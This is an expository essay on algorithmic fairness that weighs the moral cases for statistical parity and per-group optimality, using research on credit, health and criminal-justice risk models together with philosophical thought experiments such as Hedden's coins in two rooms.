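In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) measured how far the gap can fall on three standard datasets. They started from the most accurate decisions they could estimate and reversed some of them, beginning with those whose reversal lost the least accuracy. On German Credit (1,000 people) and Heritage Health (184,308), they reached exact parity while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On Adult, which covers the incomes of 46,443 people, they lost slightly more than two points.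 Models picked at random from those with similar accuracy had much larger gaps, so a firm that considers only accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest one.

Parity lowers accuracy by three points in the loan example, adding 60 errors among 2,000 applicants. If accuracy could fall by only half a point, the lender could refuse just 50 more applicants in group A, closing 5 points of the 30-point gap. The loss of accuracy is small when many people are close to the threshold or when the initial gap is small. But a small overall loss can still be a large loss for one group. If all of a half-point loss falls on a group that makes up a tenth of the population, that group's error rate rises by five points, which could easily violate per-group optimality.

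Dai and colleagues also allowed any pattern of decisions, including patterns that no ordinary training method would produce. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine what this leaves out. They first prove that, for any rule below a certain level of performance, another rule does at least as well and has equal selection rates. In the loan example, with both errors counting equally, this applies to any rule that makes at least 180 errors, the same figure as in Zhao and Gordon's bound. The lender makes 520, so an equally accurate rule with parity exists. But the lender would need to know more about who will repay to find it. With only the three score bands, it cannot satisfy parity with fewer than 580 errors.

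Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is computationally intractable in general, although a firm with full information about the population could efficiently find one that is nearly as good. A more practical problem is that an alternative rule may look good only on past data. For example, a rule could select exactly the successful applicants in an old dataset and everyone in a new one. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and perfect parity on the second, but it would be useless for future applicants.

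To see what a simple search can achieve, they trained thousands of variants of ordinary models by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They chose the variant with the smallest gap from up to 100 at a time and tested it on fresh data. On Adult, the gap shrank by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model. One type of model also performed slightly better after the search, while another performed worse. On German Credit, a small dataset where the gap was already narrow, they found no significant reduction. Dai and colleagues could remove the gap entirely on the same two datasets because their method chose decisions person by person and took each person's group into account. The variants in this search did not explicitly use group membership to make decisions.

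## The moral case for statistical parity

The costs of parity in the loan example assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and that nobody has a complaint about how they arose. Defenders of parity usually reject one of these assumptions. Their argument has three premises:

1. Groups differ in the recorded outcome because of mismeasurement or past injustice.
2. A fair rule does not pass such differences on.
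3. Only equal selection rates avoid passing them on.

If all three are true, a fair rule has to satisfy statistical parity. Each is plausible in some settings, but it is hard to find a decision for which they all hold.

### Trusting the data or assuming that groups are equal

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements available. A college might want applicants with "grit", or perseverance towards a goal, but it can observe only their answers to a survey. Nobody can compare the survey scores with the grit itself, so the college has to assume something about how the two relate.

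A decision-maker could assume that "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements are about right and a difference between groups in the data is a real difference. Or they could assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities and a difference in the data comes from flawed measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students.

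Treating groups alike overall provably avoids discrimination if the groups really are equal. Evidence of biased measurement doesn't by itself justify parity. Suppose that 60% of one group and 50% of another would succeed at a college, but a flawed test puts the second group's rate at 30%. A college that trusts the test admits the first group at twice the rate of the second, when the right ratio is 6 to 5. Admitting both groups at the same rate comes closer to that ratio, though it slightly favours the second group. If the test had put the second group's rate at 48%, trusting the test would have come closer than parity. A defender of parity therefore needs some idea of how large the measurement error is, and the flawed data can't supply it.

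Comparing individuals instead of groups doesn't avoid the choice, as Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. If members of one group find it harder to get a certain score, treating similar people similarly may mean counting their scores for more.

### Wrong labels and unjust causes

Mismeasurement and injustice are different reasons to object to a recorded difference between groups. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from Binns in which lenders' records show women repaying less often than men. If lenders let men pay late without counting it against them, the records are wrong about who is reliable. If instead women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder, the records could be right and the difference still unjust.

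Friedler and colleagues use "we're all equal" for both cases because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that the two cases raise different moral questions. They distinguish people's potential at birth from their actual abilities, and call anything that develops one person's potential more than another's "life's bias", such as schools, family income and connections.

Some of this bias may not be unjust. On one view, the advantage children gain from being read to at bedtime is never unjust, even if bedtime reading is more common in some cultures than in others. Luck egalitarians, who think that only differences for which people are responsible can justify inequality, would disagree. Rawls's theory allows some inequalities that reflect native talent, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that the worst-off do as well as possible. Whether the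 first premise is true can therefore depend on a theory of justice as well as on history, although Hertweck and colleagues think that much of the inequality in the United States is unjust under both theories.

### Health costs as a stand-in for need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that one widely used algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of illness. Less money is spent on treating Black patients because they have worse access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

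Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions, but their care cost only 12% more. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

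This is strong evidence of mismeasurement, but it counts against parity as the remedy. Black patients were only about 12% of the sample, so the biased algorithm was already selecting them at about one and a half times the rate of white patients. Parity would have reduced their share of the places to 12%. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, although it was giving them far too few places. The hospital needed a better label, such as a count of illnesses. That count is imperfect, since the sickest patients may not be those who benefit most from the programme, but it is much closer to need than cost is.

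### Recovering the accurate rule from biased data

Sometimes no better label is available. Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) examines whether a fairness constraint can compensate for biased training data. In their model, the best rules for the two groups select equal shares of each group and have equal error rates, so the groups' base rates are equal. But the training data omit some of group B's positive cases or label them as negative.

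Suppose that half of each group looks promising. Two-thirds of the promising people and one-third of the others would succeed, so the best rule selects the promising half. Now suppose that two-thirds of B's successes are missing from the data. Of every nine promising people in B, six succeeded and three failed, but the data contain only two of the successes and all three failures. A learning method that minimizes errors on these data will reject everyone in B.

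Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, can prevent this. A rule that rejected everyone in B would also have to reject every successful person in A, which would add many errors on A's accurate data. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data, because it selects two-thirds of the recorded successes in each group. But it violates statistical parity on those data, since it selects half of A and only 5 in 12 of the people remaining in B.

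Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best rule under a wide range of such biases, if the labels are not too noisy and group A is large enough. Parity does so under a narrower range. The theorem gives even someone who cares only about accuracy a good reason to take fairness constraints seriously, but it supports equal opportunity more than parity. It also assumes unlimited data and equal base rates, and the second assumption is a version of "we're all equal". *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate rule available is itself fair and robust, and that the bias meets certain conditions. Someone who doubts that the groups are equal will doubt that the most accurate rule is fair in this sense.

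### Rearrest and violent reoffending

Criminal records pose the same problem, but there is no equivalent of a medical examination to settle it, because researchers usually can't measure actual reoffending. According to *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), they therefore have to assume something, for example that the groups reoffend equally often or that the arrest records are accurate.

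Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that biased arrest data undermine the usual estimates of the cost of fairness. Using a dataset of 60,789 records, they compared the COMPAS scores of Black people with those of other people with similar characteristics. They tried reweighting the records, matching similar people and a machine learning method called a causal forest. They estimated that being Black raised a person's risk score by 12% to 19%. This is an effect of race only if the comparison holds every other relevant characteristic constant. They mention criminal history as a relevant characteristic, but their table of variables has no count of prior offences.

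They then trained a standard model and searched for a version that satisfied statistical parity. Their results show how both versions classified 1,244 people, and whether those people were arrested again within two years:

| | Black people, standard model | Black people, parity model | Others, standard model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
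| High risk, not rearrested | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |

The parity model equalizes the rates by labelling 98% of people low risk. The number of people wrongly labelled high risk falls from 90 to 3, which benefits the people no longer mislabelled. But the model identifies only 20 of the 441 people who were rearrested, compared with 210 for the standard model. Its accuracy is about 66%, versus about 65% for labelling everybody low risk. Parity does not require labelling so many people low risk, since a court could also satisfy it by detaining 30% of each group.

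Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that predictions should not be judged by their accuracy about rearrest. Courts mainly want to know whether someone will commit a violent crime, while rearrests include minor offences and depend on policing. They cite figures in which Black people are an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. They also cite studies that found no racial difference in violent offending after controlling for income, neighbourhood and similar factors. However, a parity argument based on mismeasurement requires the groups' overall rates of offending to be equal. Studies with such controls help to explain the causes of crime, but they do not show that the overall rates are equal.

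The case against rearrest as a label is strong, especially for drug offences. But this does not show that the parity model is just as good at predicting violent crime, because the paper does not test either model on violent reoffending. It also acknowledges that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little.

The COMPAS figures suggest that statistical parity corrects too much as a remedy for biased rearrest data. The rearrest rate was 42% for Black people and 29% for others. If the true rate was 29% for everyone and excessive arrests of Black people explain the whole gap, about 84 of the 262 Black people who were rearrested would have been rearrested only because of unequal policing. But the parity model labels 143 more of the 262 low risk than the standard model does, so unequal policing could not explain at least 59 of these additional errors. Corbett-Davies and colleagues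 used arrests for violent crime to estimate that parity would increase violent crime by 9%. Police bias may affect those arrests too, so the true increase is uncertain, but nothing in the COMPAS data shows that it is zero.

### Who owes the correction?

The second premise is that a fair rule does not pass on differences caused by mismeasurement or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues reconstruct a defence of it based on responsibility. People don't control how others measure them or which neighbourhood and school they grow up in, so it seems unfair to make them worse off because of these things. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) begins with a similar idea from President Lyndon Johnson, that a runner who has spent years in chains does not get a fair race just by being brought to the starting line.

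This is a good reason not to place the burden on applicants, but it doesn't settle who should bear it. The answer is fairly easy when the label is wrong. A lender that underestimates how reliably group B repays has made its own mistake and should correct it. When the difference is real but has unjust causes, the answer depends much more on who is deciding.

If the lender in the loan example approves 300 people from B's bottom band, about 210 of them will default. The lender may have had no part in making these borrowers poor, and it will probably recover some of its losses by charging other borrowers more, including poor ones. A lender that refused for decades to serve B's neighbourhoods owes them something for that refusal, and has a stronger duty to accept losses.

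Schools have a further reason to act, because teaching can reduce the difference. Friedler and colleagues describe a college that sees itself as a social equalizer and admits people from different class backgrounds at similar rates. Another college might admit only those with the highest achievement when they apply. Citing the economist John Roemer, the paper attributes this disagreement to different views about when in life opportunities should be equalized, after which people are responsible for their own choices. On this view, a college has more reason to compensate an 18-year-old for a bad school than an employer has to compensate a 40-year-old.

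The state can spread the cost over all taxpayers and, unlike a lender, can act on the causes. Luck egalitarianism, as Hertweck and colleagues describe it, makes government responsible for leveling the playing field. A state could guarantee the 300 loans, for example, although this would protect the lender and not the borrowers' credit records. When the state decides who stays in jail before trial, however, victims of crime bear much of the harm from a mistaken release. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would also make companies that sell risk models liable for some of the harm from misclassification, which marginalized groups now mostly bear. This would give the companies a reason to choose better labels.

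A defender of parity can answer that governments often do nothing, which leaves the burden on the applicants, who are the least responsible for it. That supports a duty on lenders to bear some of it. But parity sets the lender's share by the size of the gap between groups and ignores how much the lender contributed to that gap and how much it can afford, though both seem relevant.

### Whether only equal selection will do

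Parity was the wrong remedy for the hospital algorithm, and it overcorrects when injustice explains only part of a difference between groups. Hertweck and colleagues test a more careful rule, which requires parity if and only if groups have equal potential at birth and either mismeasurement or unjust "life's bias" later separates them. They argue that these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for requiring parity.

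Their counterexample to the "if" involves a painful congenital disorder that greatly shortens life. Everyone has the same baseline risk, but pollution during pregnancy increases it, and discrimination has left mothers in one group too poor to move away from chemical factories. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes a migraine about once a month. A perfectly accurate test would select patients from the poorer group at a higher rate, which violates parity. Equalizing the rates would mean leaving a sick child untreated or treating a healthy one. Someone would be worse off and nobody better off, so no one has a reason to want parity, even though the cause of the difference is unjust.

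The example depends on everybody wanting an accurate decision, whereas most loan applicants want the loan. Hertweck and colleagues respond that other benefits can also harm the people who receive them. A demanding university may be bad for a student who can't keep up, and release may be bad for someone who reoffends and returns to prison with a longer record. This makes the cases more alike, but they still differ because someone who is refused as a result of bad schooling loses an opportunity, while a healthy child who goes untreated loses nothing.

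Hertweck and colleagues imagine drones rescuing people from a flood to show that parity can matter even without past injustice. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because each slightly and innocently prefers its own company. A drone is more likely to save someone in the city, so the plan that saves the most lives gives the city group perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. Everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb. They conclude that fairness favours equal chances, though they would balance fairness against the number of lives saved. They consider this example less conclusive than the medical one.

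If they are right, parity has a moral basis that does not depend on the groups' history. But the equal claims in this example belong to individuals. If both groups were spread evenly between the city and the suburbs, a plan that abandoned the suburbs would satisfy parity and be just as unfair to the people who lived there. Parity is useful in the flood example because group membership happens to correlate with who gets left behind. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at how decisions distribute benefits and harms, as well as what caused the differences between groups.

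### Levelling down

The easiest way to reach parity in the loan example is to refuse 300 more people in A, which gives nobody in B a loan. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, regard such results as a general fault in the field. Many fairness measures only compare performance or outcomes between groups, so a designer can satisfy them by levelling down, which means making the better-off group, or even every group, worse off. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default", and it conflicts with what they take to be the field's aim of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. They also find that researchers do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify levelling down in practice, and they propose focusing on harms instead.

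This is a serious problem for arguments from past injustice. If injustice has deprived members of B of opportunities, refusing loans to members of A does not restore those opportunities.

Some egalitarians reply that equality is valuable in itself, so levelling down makes things better in one respect even if it makes them worse overall. The position is coherent, but it doesn't show that equality is worth 300 loans, and someone who holds it could still oppose levelling down in every realistic case.

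A more practical egalitarian reply is that people often compete for the same goods. If members of A and B bid for the same houses, giving fewer mortgages to A may lower prices and help buyers in B. When the number of places is fixed, as at many colleges, each place that A loses goes to someone in B, so there is no levelling down in the strict sense. The levelling-down objection is strongest for goods whose value to one person doesn't depend on whether others have them, such as a correct diagnosis.

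According to the expressive reply, if a bank refuses members of one group far more often than others, people may take this as a judgement that the group is untrustworthy, which can damage its members' standing even if every score is accurate. Equal selection rates would avoid this. The argument has some force for visible decisions, such as who goes to jail or attends a leading university, but less for lending, since few applicants know a bank's approval rates. Levelling down is also an odd way to express respect for B, because B's rejected applicants are still rejected, and rejected applicants from A may blame B. Whether equal rates improve a group's standing is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between levelling up and levelling down.

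Defenders of parity can also accept the objection and rule out any solution that lowers a group's approval rate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study of American mortgage applications, co-written by Khern-am-nuai, in which a fairness constraint raised approvals from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for others. The gap in approval rates shrank from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. The false positive rate increased by 362%, but the study used the original lender's decisions as labels, so a "false positive" was an application that the lender had turned down, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The study therefore shows that parity is possible without levelling down, but not how many of the new borrowers would have kept up their payments.

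## The moral case for per-group optimality

Statistical parity gives no weight to whether the extra borrowers in that mortgage study could repay. The argument for per-group optimality begins with how well a rule judges people. It too has three premises:

1. People have a claim to a decision based on the best available estimate of what matters to it.
2. A rule fitted to the majority denies that claim to other people.
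3. A group has no complaint against a rule if every alternative would judge its members less accurately.

The first two premises make accuracy for each group a requirement of fairness. The third makes it sufficient, so a group with a low approval rate or a high error rate has no grounds to object if no better rule was available. Most critics reject the third premise, but the first two need qualifying too.

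### A claim to the best estimate

The first premise is easiest to defend in medicine. A blood test for diabetes is valuable for someone who is ill but a nuisance for someone who is healthy. If the benefit of early treatment is 50 times the burden of the test, testing is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 2%, according to the calculation in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Poor risk estimates lead to pointless tests for some people and missed treatment for others, and no other patient benefits from these mistakes.

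This claim does not depend on how anyone else is treated. If a college had good evidence about who would succeed but admitted people by lottery, it would violate the first premise while treating every group alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints, but leaves open whether the non-comparative ones are about fairness. Someone who thinks fairness is always comparative could instead accept the first premise as a principle of justice or good administration.

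"Best available" also needs a limit. A lender might predict repayment better by reading applicants' private messages, but it doesn't owe them that. A duty to make a reasonable effort is more plausible, and it may not be very demanding, since a few features often provide most of the predictive power.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives a clearer example, in which a bank ignores information it already has. The bank scores people by postcode alone so that it can turn away Black applicants whose income and credit history show they are creditworthy. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. As with the malicious decision-maker in the earlier bail example, the scores can be calibrated, and per-group optimality rules out the policy only if some benchmark rules use the ignored information.

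The rule must also estimate "what matters to the decision". A rule that predicts arrests as well as possible for every group satisfies the formula for per-group optimality, but it doesn't satisfy the first premise if the court cares about crime. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that an auditor can't detect such errors from the biased data alone.

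### When one pattern does not fit everyone

In the earlier college example, a signal that predicted success in group A predicted failure in the much smaller group B, and the pooled rule was wrong about 80% of B. Real differences are usually less extreme. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a survey of about 15,000 American adults in which Asian Americans had diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. A model that uses only age and body mass index therefore underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. Using this model with a nominal threshold of 1.5% in effect means testing white patients whose actual risk is above 1% and Asian patients whose actual risk is above 3%.

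This supports the second premise, but the majority is worse off too, because some white patients get tests they don't need. Whether the model may use race to correct the error is a separate question, which involves the objection to being judged as a member of a group.

The second premise is false when the same pattern holds in every group. A model trained only on white men could then work for everybody, given enough examples. In the hospital data discussed earlier, a model of health costs that ignored race was calibrated for both Black and white patients, although cost was the wrong thing to predict. Finding out whether a pooled rule fails some group therefore requires searching, in each case, for a rule that does better for that group.

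### Coins in two rooms

The best-known support for the third premise is a thought experiment in the philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Everyone gets a random coin and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if that number is above 0.5.

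Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
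| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, including statistical parity, equal error rates and predictive parity. The method violates ten of them, even though the rooms have equal base rates. Yet the method seems perfectly fair, since it ignores which room people are in and uses the only relevant fact about them. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

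Calibration within groups is the only criterion that Hedden's argument does not rule out as a necessary condition of fairness. Hedden also defends it on the grounds that without it, the same score would be evidence of different things for people in different groups. But Hedden thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and accepts that violations of the other criteria may be evidence of hidden unfairness.

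Per-group optimality is not among the eleven criteria, but the method satisfies it because nobody who knows only the labels and the rooms could do better in either room. People in room B suffer twice as many mistakes as people in room A, yet they seem to have no complaint, as the third premise claims.

The example gives less support to the idea that per-group optimality is necessary for fairness. Suppose the predictor ignored the labels and gave everyone a score of 0.5. These scores would be calibrated in both rooms and favour neither, but predictions based on them would be wrong half the time. So by Hedden's own test, a rule can violate per-group optimality without being unfair to either room. The rule is flawed because it ignores good evidence, so the requirement depends on the non-comparative claim in the first premise.

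Some philosophers doubt that even calibration is necessary. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that judgements about algorithms should match judgements about ordinary discrimination in the job market. It tentatively concludes that in some cases a decision-maker may equalize error rates even if doing so sacrifices calibration.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's argument is correct but deny that it applies to most machine learning. They distinguish predictions based on data about one individual from predictions based on data about many people. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender can't test a loan applicant this way and has to rely on how similar people behaved. According to Hertweck's 2023 summary of the paper, the criteria that Hedden rejects might still be necessary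 for predictions based on data about many people.

This identifies a real difference, but Hedden's paper also has a second version of the example that seems to avoid the objection. In this version, any calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults or reoffending, trained on any number of people, is applied to subjects who are randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates in the rooms may differ, but that doesn't make the algorithm unfair to anyone in either room. The example works because the rooms have nothing to do with anyone's prospects, and it doesn't depend on the data coming from one individual.

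Unlike group membership in Hedden's example, race and sex affect where people live, what they earn and how others record their behaviour. Hedden acknowledges the difference and replies that one case is enough to show that a criterion isn't always necessary for fairness. The reply is valid, but it leaves open whether unequal error rates are unfair in a society where group membership does affect people's prospects.

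### Base-rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another criterion in 2022, called base-rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

$$E[S \mid A=a] - E[S \mid A=b] \;=\; P(Y=1 \mid A=a) - P(Y=1 \mid A=b).$$

As Eva (2024) explains in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, the idea is that a difference in treatment requires a proportionate difference between the people treated. For example, it would be unfair to predict that women reoffend about as often as men if they in fact reoffend much less often.

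Base-rate tracking is weaker than calibration within groups, which makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Anyone who thinks that calibration is necessary for fairness must therefore think the same of base-rate tracking, and the coin example satisfies both. But base-rate tracking can still expose a fault allowed by the looser version of calibration, which requires only that a score mean the same thing in every group. Suppose the lender in the loan example gives everyone in the bottom band a score of 0.05 instead of 0.3. A score of 0.05 still means a 30% chance of repaying in both groups, but the average scores are now 0.64 in A and 0.385 in B. This gap of 25.5 points exaggerates how much riskier B is, since the base rates differ by only 18 points. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva argues partly for this reason that the looser version is not sufficient for fairness.

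However, a group's average score can match its base rate even when many decisions about its members are wrong. In the college example, the pooled data give a score of 0.74 for people with the signal and 0.26 for people without it. Half of each group has the signal, so the average score in both groups is 0.5, which is also the base rate in both. Base-rate tracking holds exactly, although the college is wrong about four-fifths of B. A defender of per-group optimality can therefore accept base-rate tracking as a minimum for scores but needs a stronger requirement for decisions.

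One must also choose whether to compare differences or ratios. Stewart and colleagues give an example in which two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3 and average scores of 5/6 and 1/2. The groups' base rates differ by 1/3, and so do their average scores, so the difference version is satisfied. The ratio version is not, because the first group's average score is 1.25 times its base rate and the second's is 1.5 times. If the score predicts something bad, the second group can reasonably complain that it exaggerates their risk more than the first group's.

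### One threshold for everyone

The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommended that decision-makers "treat similarly risky people similarly" by estimating each person's risk as well as they can and then applying the same threshold to everyone. As shown earlier, this rule is best for every group at once if the estimates are accurate and the loss is a sum over individuals.

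The expanded version of 2023 defends the policy by showing how departing from it affects people. If doctors had accurate estimates of diabetes risk and tested everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To test 75% of each group, they could raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Both groups would then be worse off, because some Asian Americans would miss a worthwhile test and some white Americans would have a test that wasn't worthwhile.

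*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also proves that, for almost every set of smooth risk distributions, the best policy violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates. If they do hold, a tiny change in either group's distribution usually breaks them.

In the diabetes example, everybody agrees on the value of a test, there are enough tests for everyone, and testing one patient doesn't affect another. If any of these conditions fails, a single threshold is harder to defend. The 2018 version already accepted that a bank might set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and that a college might do so because all students benefit from a diverse student body. Such policies can violate per-group optimality when the loss counts only errors, so the paper supports the third premise for some decisions but not as a general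 principle.

Its example of a scarce resource is the hospital care programme discussed earlier. If the roughly 1,000 places go to the patients most likely to have high costs, 758 of those enrolled do have high costs and 205 are Black. Requiring parity lowers these numbers to 747 and 113. Among women aged 25 to 34, though, parity increases the number of Black patients. The paper recommends comparing the possible outcomes directly and choosing among those where no aim can be improved without sacrificing another, which requires judging how much each aim is worth.

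### Whose loss counts

The third premise assumes that accurate decisions are good for the group. But the loss being minimized usually reflects the decision-maker's interests, so decisions that are accurate by that measure may do little for the people affected. If a lender wrongly approves a loan, both the lender and the borrower suffer. But if a court wrongly detains someone, almost all the harm falls on the detainee and their family, and the loss includes that harm only if the court chooses to count it.

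Suppose a court considers a crime by a released defendant nine times as bad as a needless detention. It then detains everyone with a risk above 10%. In each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, some have a risk of 20% and the rest have a risk of 5%. The higher-risk defendants number 200 in the first group and 500 in the second. The court detains all of them, including 160 and 400 people, respectively, who would have committed no crime. If it considered the two errors equally bad, its threshold would be 50% and it would detain nobody. Each policy satisfies per-group optimality under its own loss, but the first causes 560 more needless detentions, 400 of them in the second group.

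One reply is to use a loss that reflects the interests of the people affected, which works for diabetes because both kinds of error harm the patient. But if the loss for loans counts only whether applicants get what they want, the best rule for every group is to approve everybody. If there were only 1,000 loans for the 2,000 applicants, the best rule for each group would give that group all the loans, so no rule could be optimal for both groups.

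The loss therefore has to balance the interests of applicants, lenders and anyone else the decision affects. The formula for per-group optimality stays the same, but much of the moral argument is then about what the loss should be. Hedden makes a similar point about the criteria that the coin example violates. Whether a violation harms a group depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for people, which varies with how a decision-maker uses the predictions.

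A partial solution is to separate the two questions. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, suggest that designers test a model at a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it. A model that performs well for each group throughout this range doesn't depend on one institution's view of how serious each kind of error is. But someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable, and the people most affected, such as defendants, often have little influence on that decision.

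### Groups with poorer data

A group may also complain that even the best available rule for it is bad, perhaps because engineers collected less data about its members or measured them less carefully. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of a paper by Petersen, Holm and colleagues, medical models can perform worse for some patients because of underrepresentation, noisier measurements, biased records of outcomes or the way patients come to be included in the data.

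The diabetes example shows how this can hurt people. If the records of age and body mass index are unreliable for Asian patients, a model trained on them pulls everyone's estimated risk towards the average. It then recommends tests for 97% of Asian patients instead of 81%, so many have tests that better data would have shown to be unnecessary. The scores are still calibrated, and the rule may even be the best those records allow, in which case it satisfies per-group optimality.

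Lazar and Stone argue that a model can be unjust in itself, apart from any decision someone makes with it. On their principle, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They support this principle by arguing that designers tend to treat the experience of advantaged people as normal, so their tools work better for those people and help keep others at a disadvantage. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm.

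The seriousness of the injustice depends on what caused the poor performance and how avoidable it is. The injustice is less serious if the cause is innocent and statistical, such as having more people near the threshold, and more serious if the model was trained on the results of past injustice. The organisation's power also matters, so a state has less excuse than a small contractor. Lazar and Stone agree with Hedden that there is no injustice in the coin example, but they think that conclusion does not carry over to an unjust society. Even the coin game would begin to seem less fair if people played it repeatedly for real rewards.

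A defender of per-group optimality can accept most of this by treating data collection as part of what is "available". If a hospital could cheaply measure Asian patients properly, the rule trained on bad measurements is not the best available one. But this doesn't settle how to spend a limited budget. Suppose the college has 900 records from A and 100 from B, and can afford another 500. If each group's excess error shrinks with the square root of its number of records, collecting all 500 from A cuts A's excess by about 20%, while collecting them all from B cuts B's by about 59%. Averaged over all applicants, either choice cuts excess error by about 15%. Overall accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer A, and Lazar and Stone's principle favours B if B is systematically disadvantaged.

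As in the earlier comparison with minimax fairness, per-group optimality provides no guidance if the college may not use group membership. With their principle, Lazar and Stone at least identify the relevant question, which is whether A's losses would be out of proportion to B's gains. They don't give an exact answer, and reasonable people could disagree about replacing the pooled rule with a lottery.

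Performance need not be equal across groups. Engelmann, Bernabeu and Storkey, in *Parity in predictive performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness*, point out that requiring equality would assume that all groups are equally hard to predict. They propose judging a model by how much of the possible accuracy it achieves for each group. This relative measure is close to per-group optimality and has the same weakness, because it defines what is possible by the existing data.

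### Accurate predictions in an unjust society

Even with good data, the right label and a reasonable loss, an accurate rule may refuse more people in a group because an earlier injustice made its members poorer. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) notes that algorithms predict bad outcomes far more often for members of disadvantaged groups, even when the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. If each refusal makes the next one more likely, accurate decisions can keep the group poor.

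Hedden replies that the algorithm may not be the best place to intervene. He compares the problem to a charge for driving into a city at busy times, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. Exempting poorer drivers would weaken the charge, so the city would do better to keep it and cut their taxes. Similarly, a state could leave accurate predictions alone and address inequality through reparations, criminal justice reform or the tax system. Lazar and Stone add that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process.

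The weakness of this reply is that the better policy may never be adopted. Hedden concedes that reparations may be politically impossible, that a company selling a risk model can't change the tax code, and that even a fair algorithm can reinforce stereotypes. Hedden also accepts that in some such cases there is good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself. This concession makes it hard to use the third premise to settle what a decision-maker ought to do, since a group with no complaint about a rule's accuracy might still have a strong complaint about its use.

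An institution can also change how it responds to a prediction without changing the prediction. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) proposes responding to risk with support. For example, if a model predicts that someone will miss a court date, the court could arrange transport instead of detaining them. Accurate predictions then help the disadvantaged group by directing support to the people who need it. This approach is much less useful to a lender, because the obvious form of support is the loan itself.

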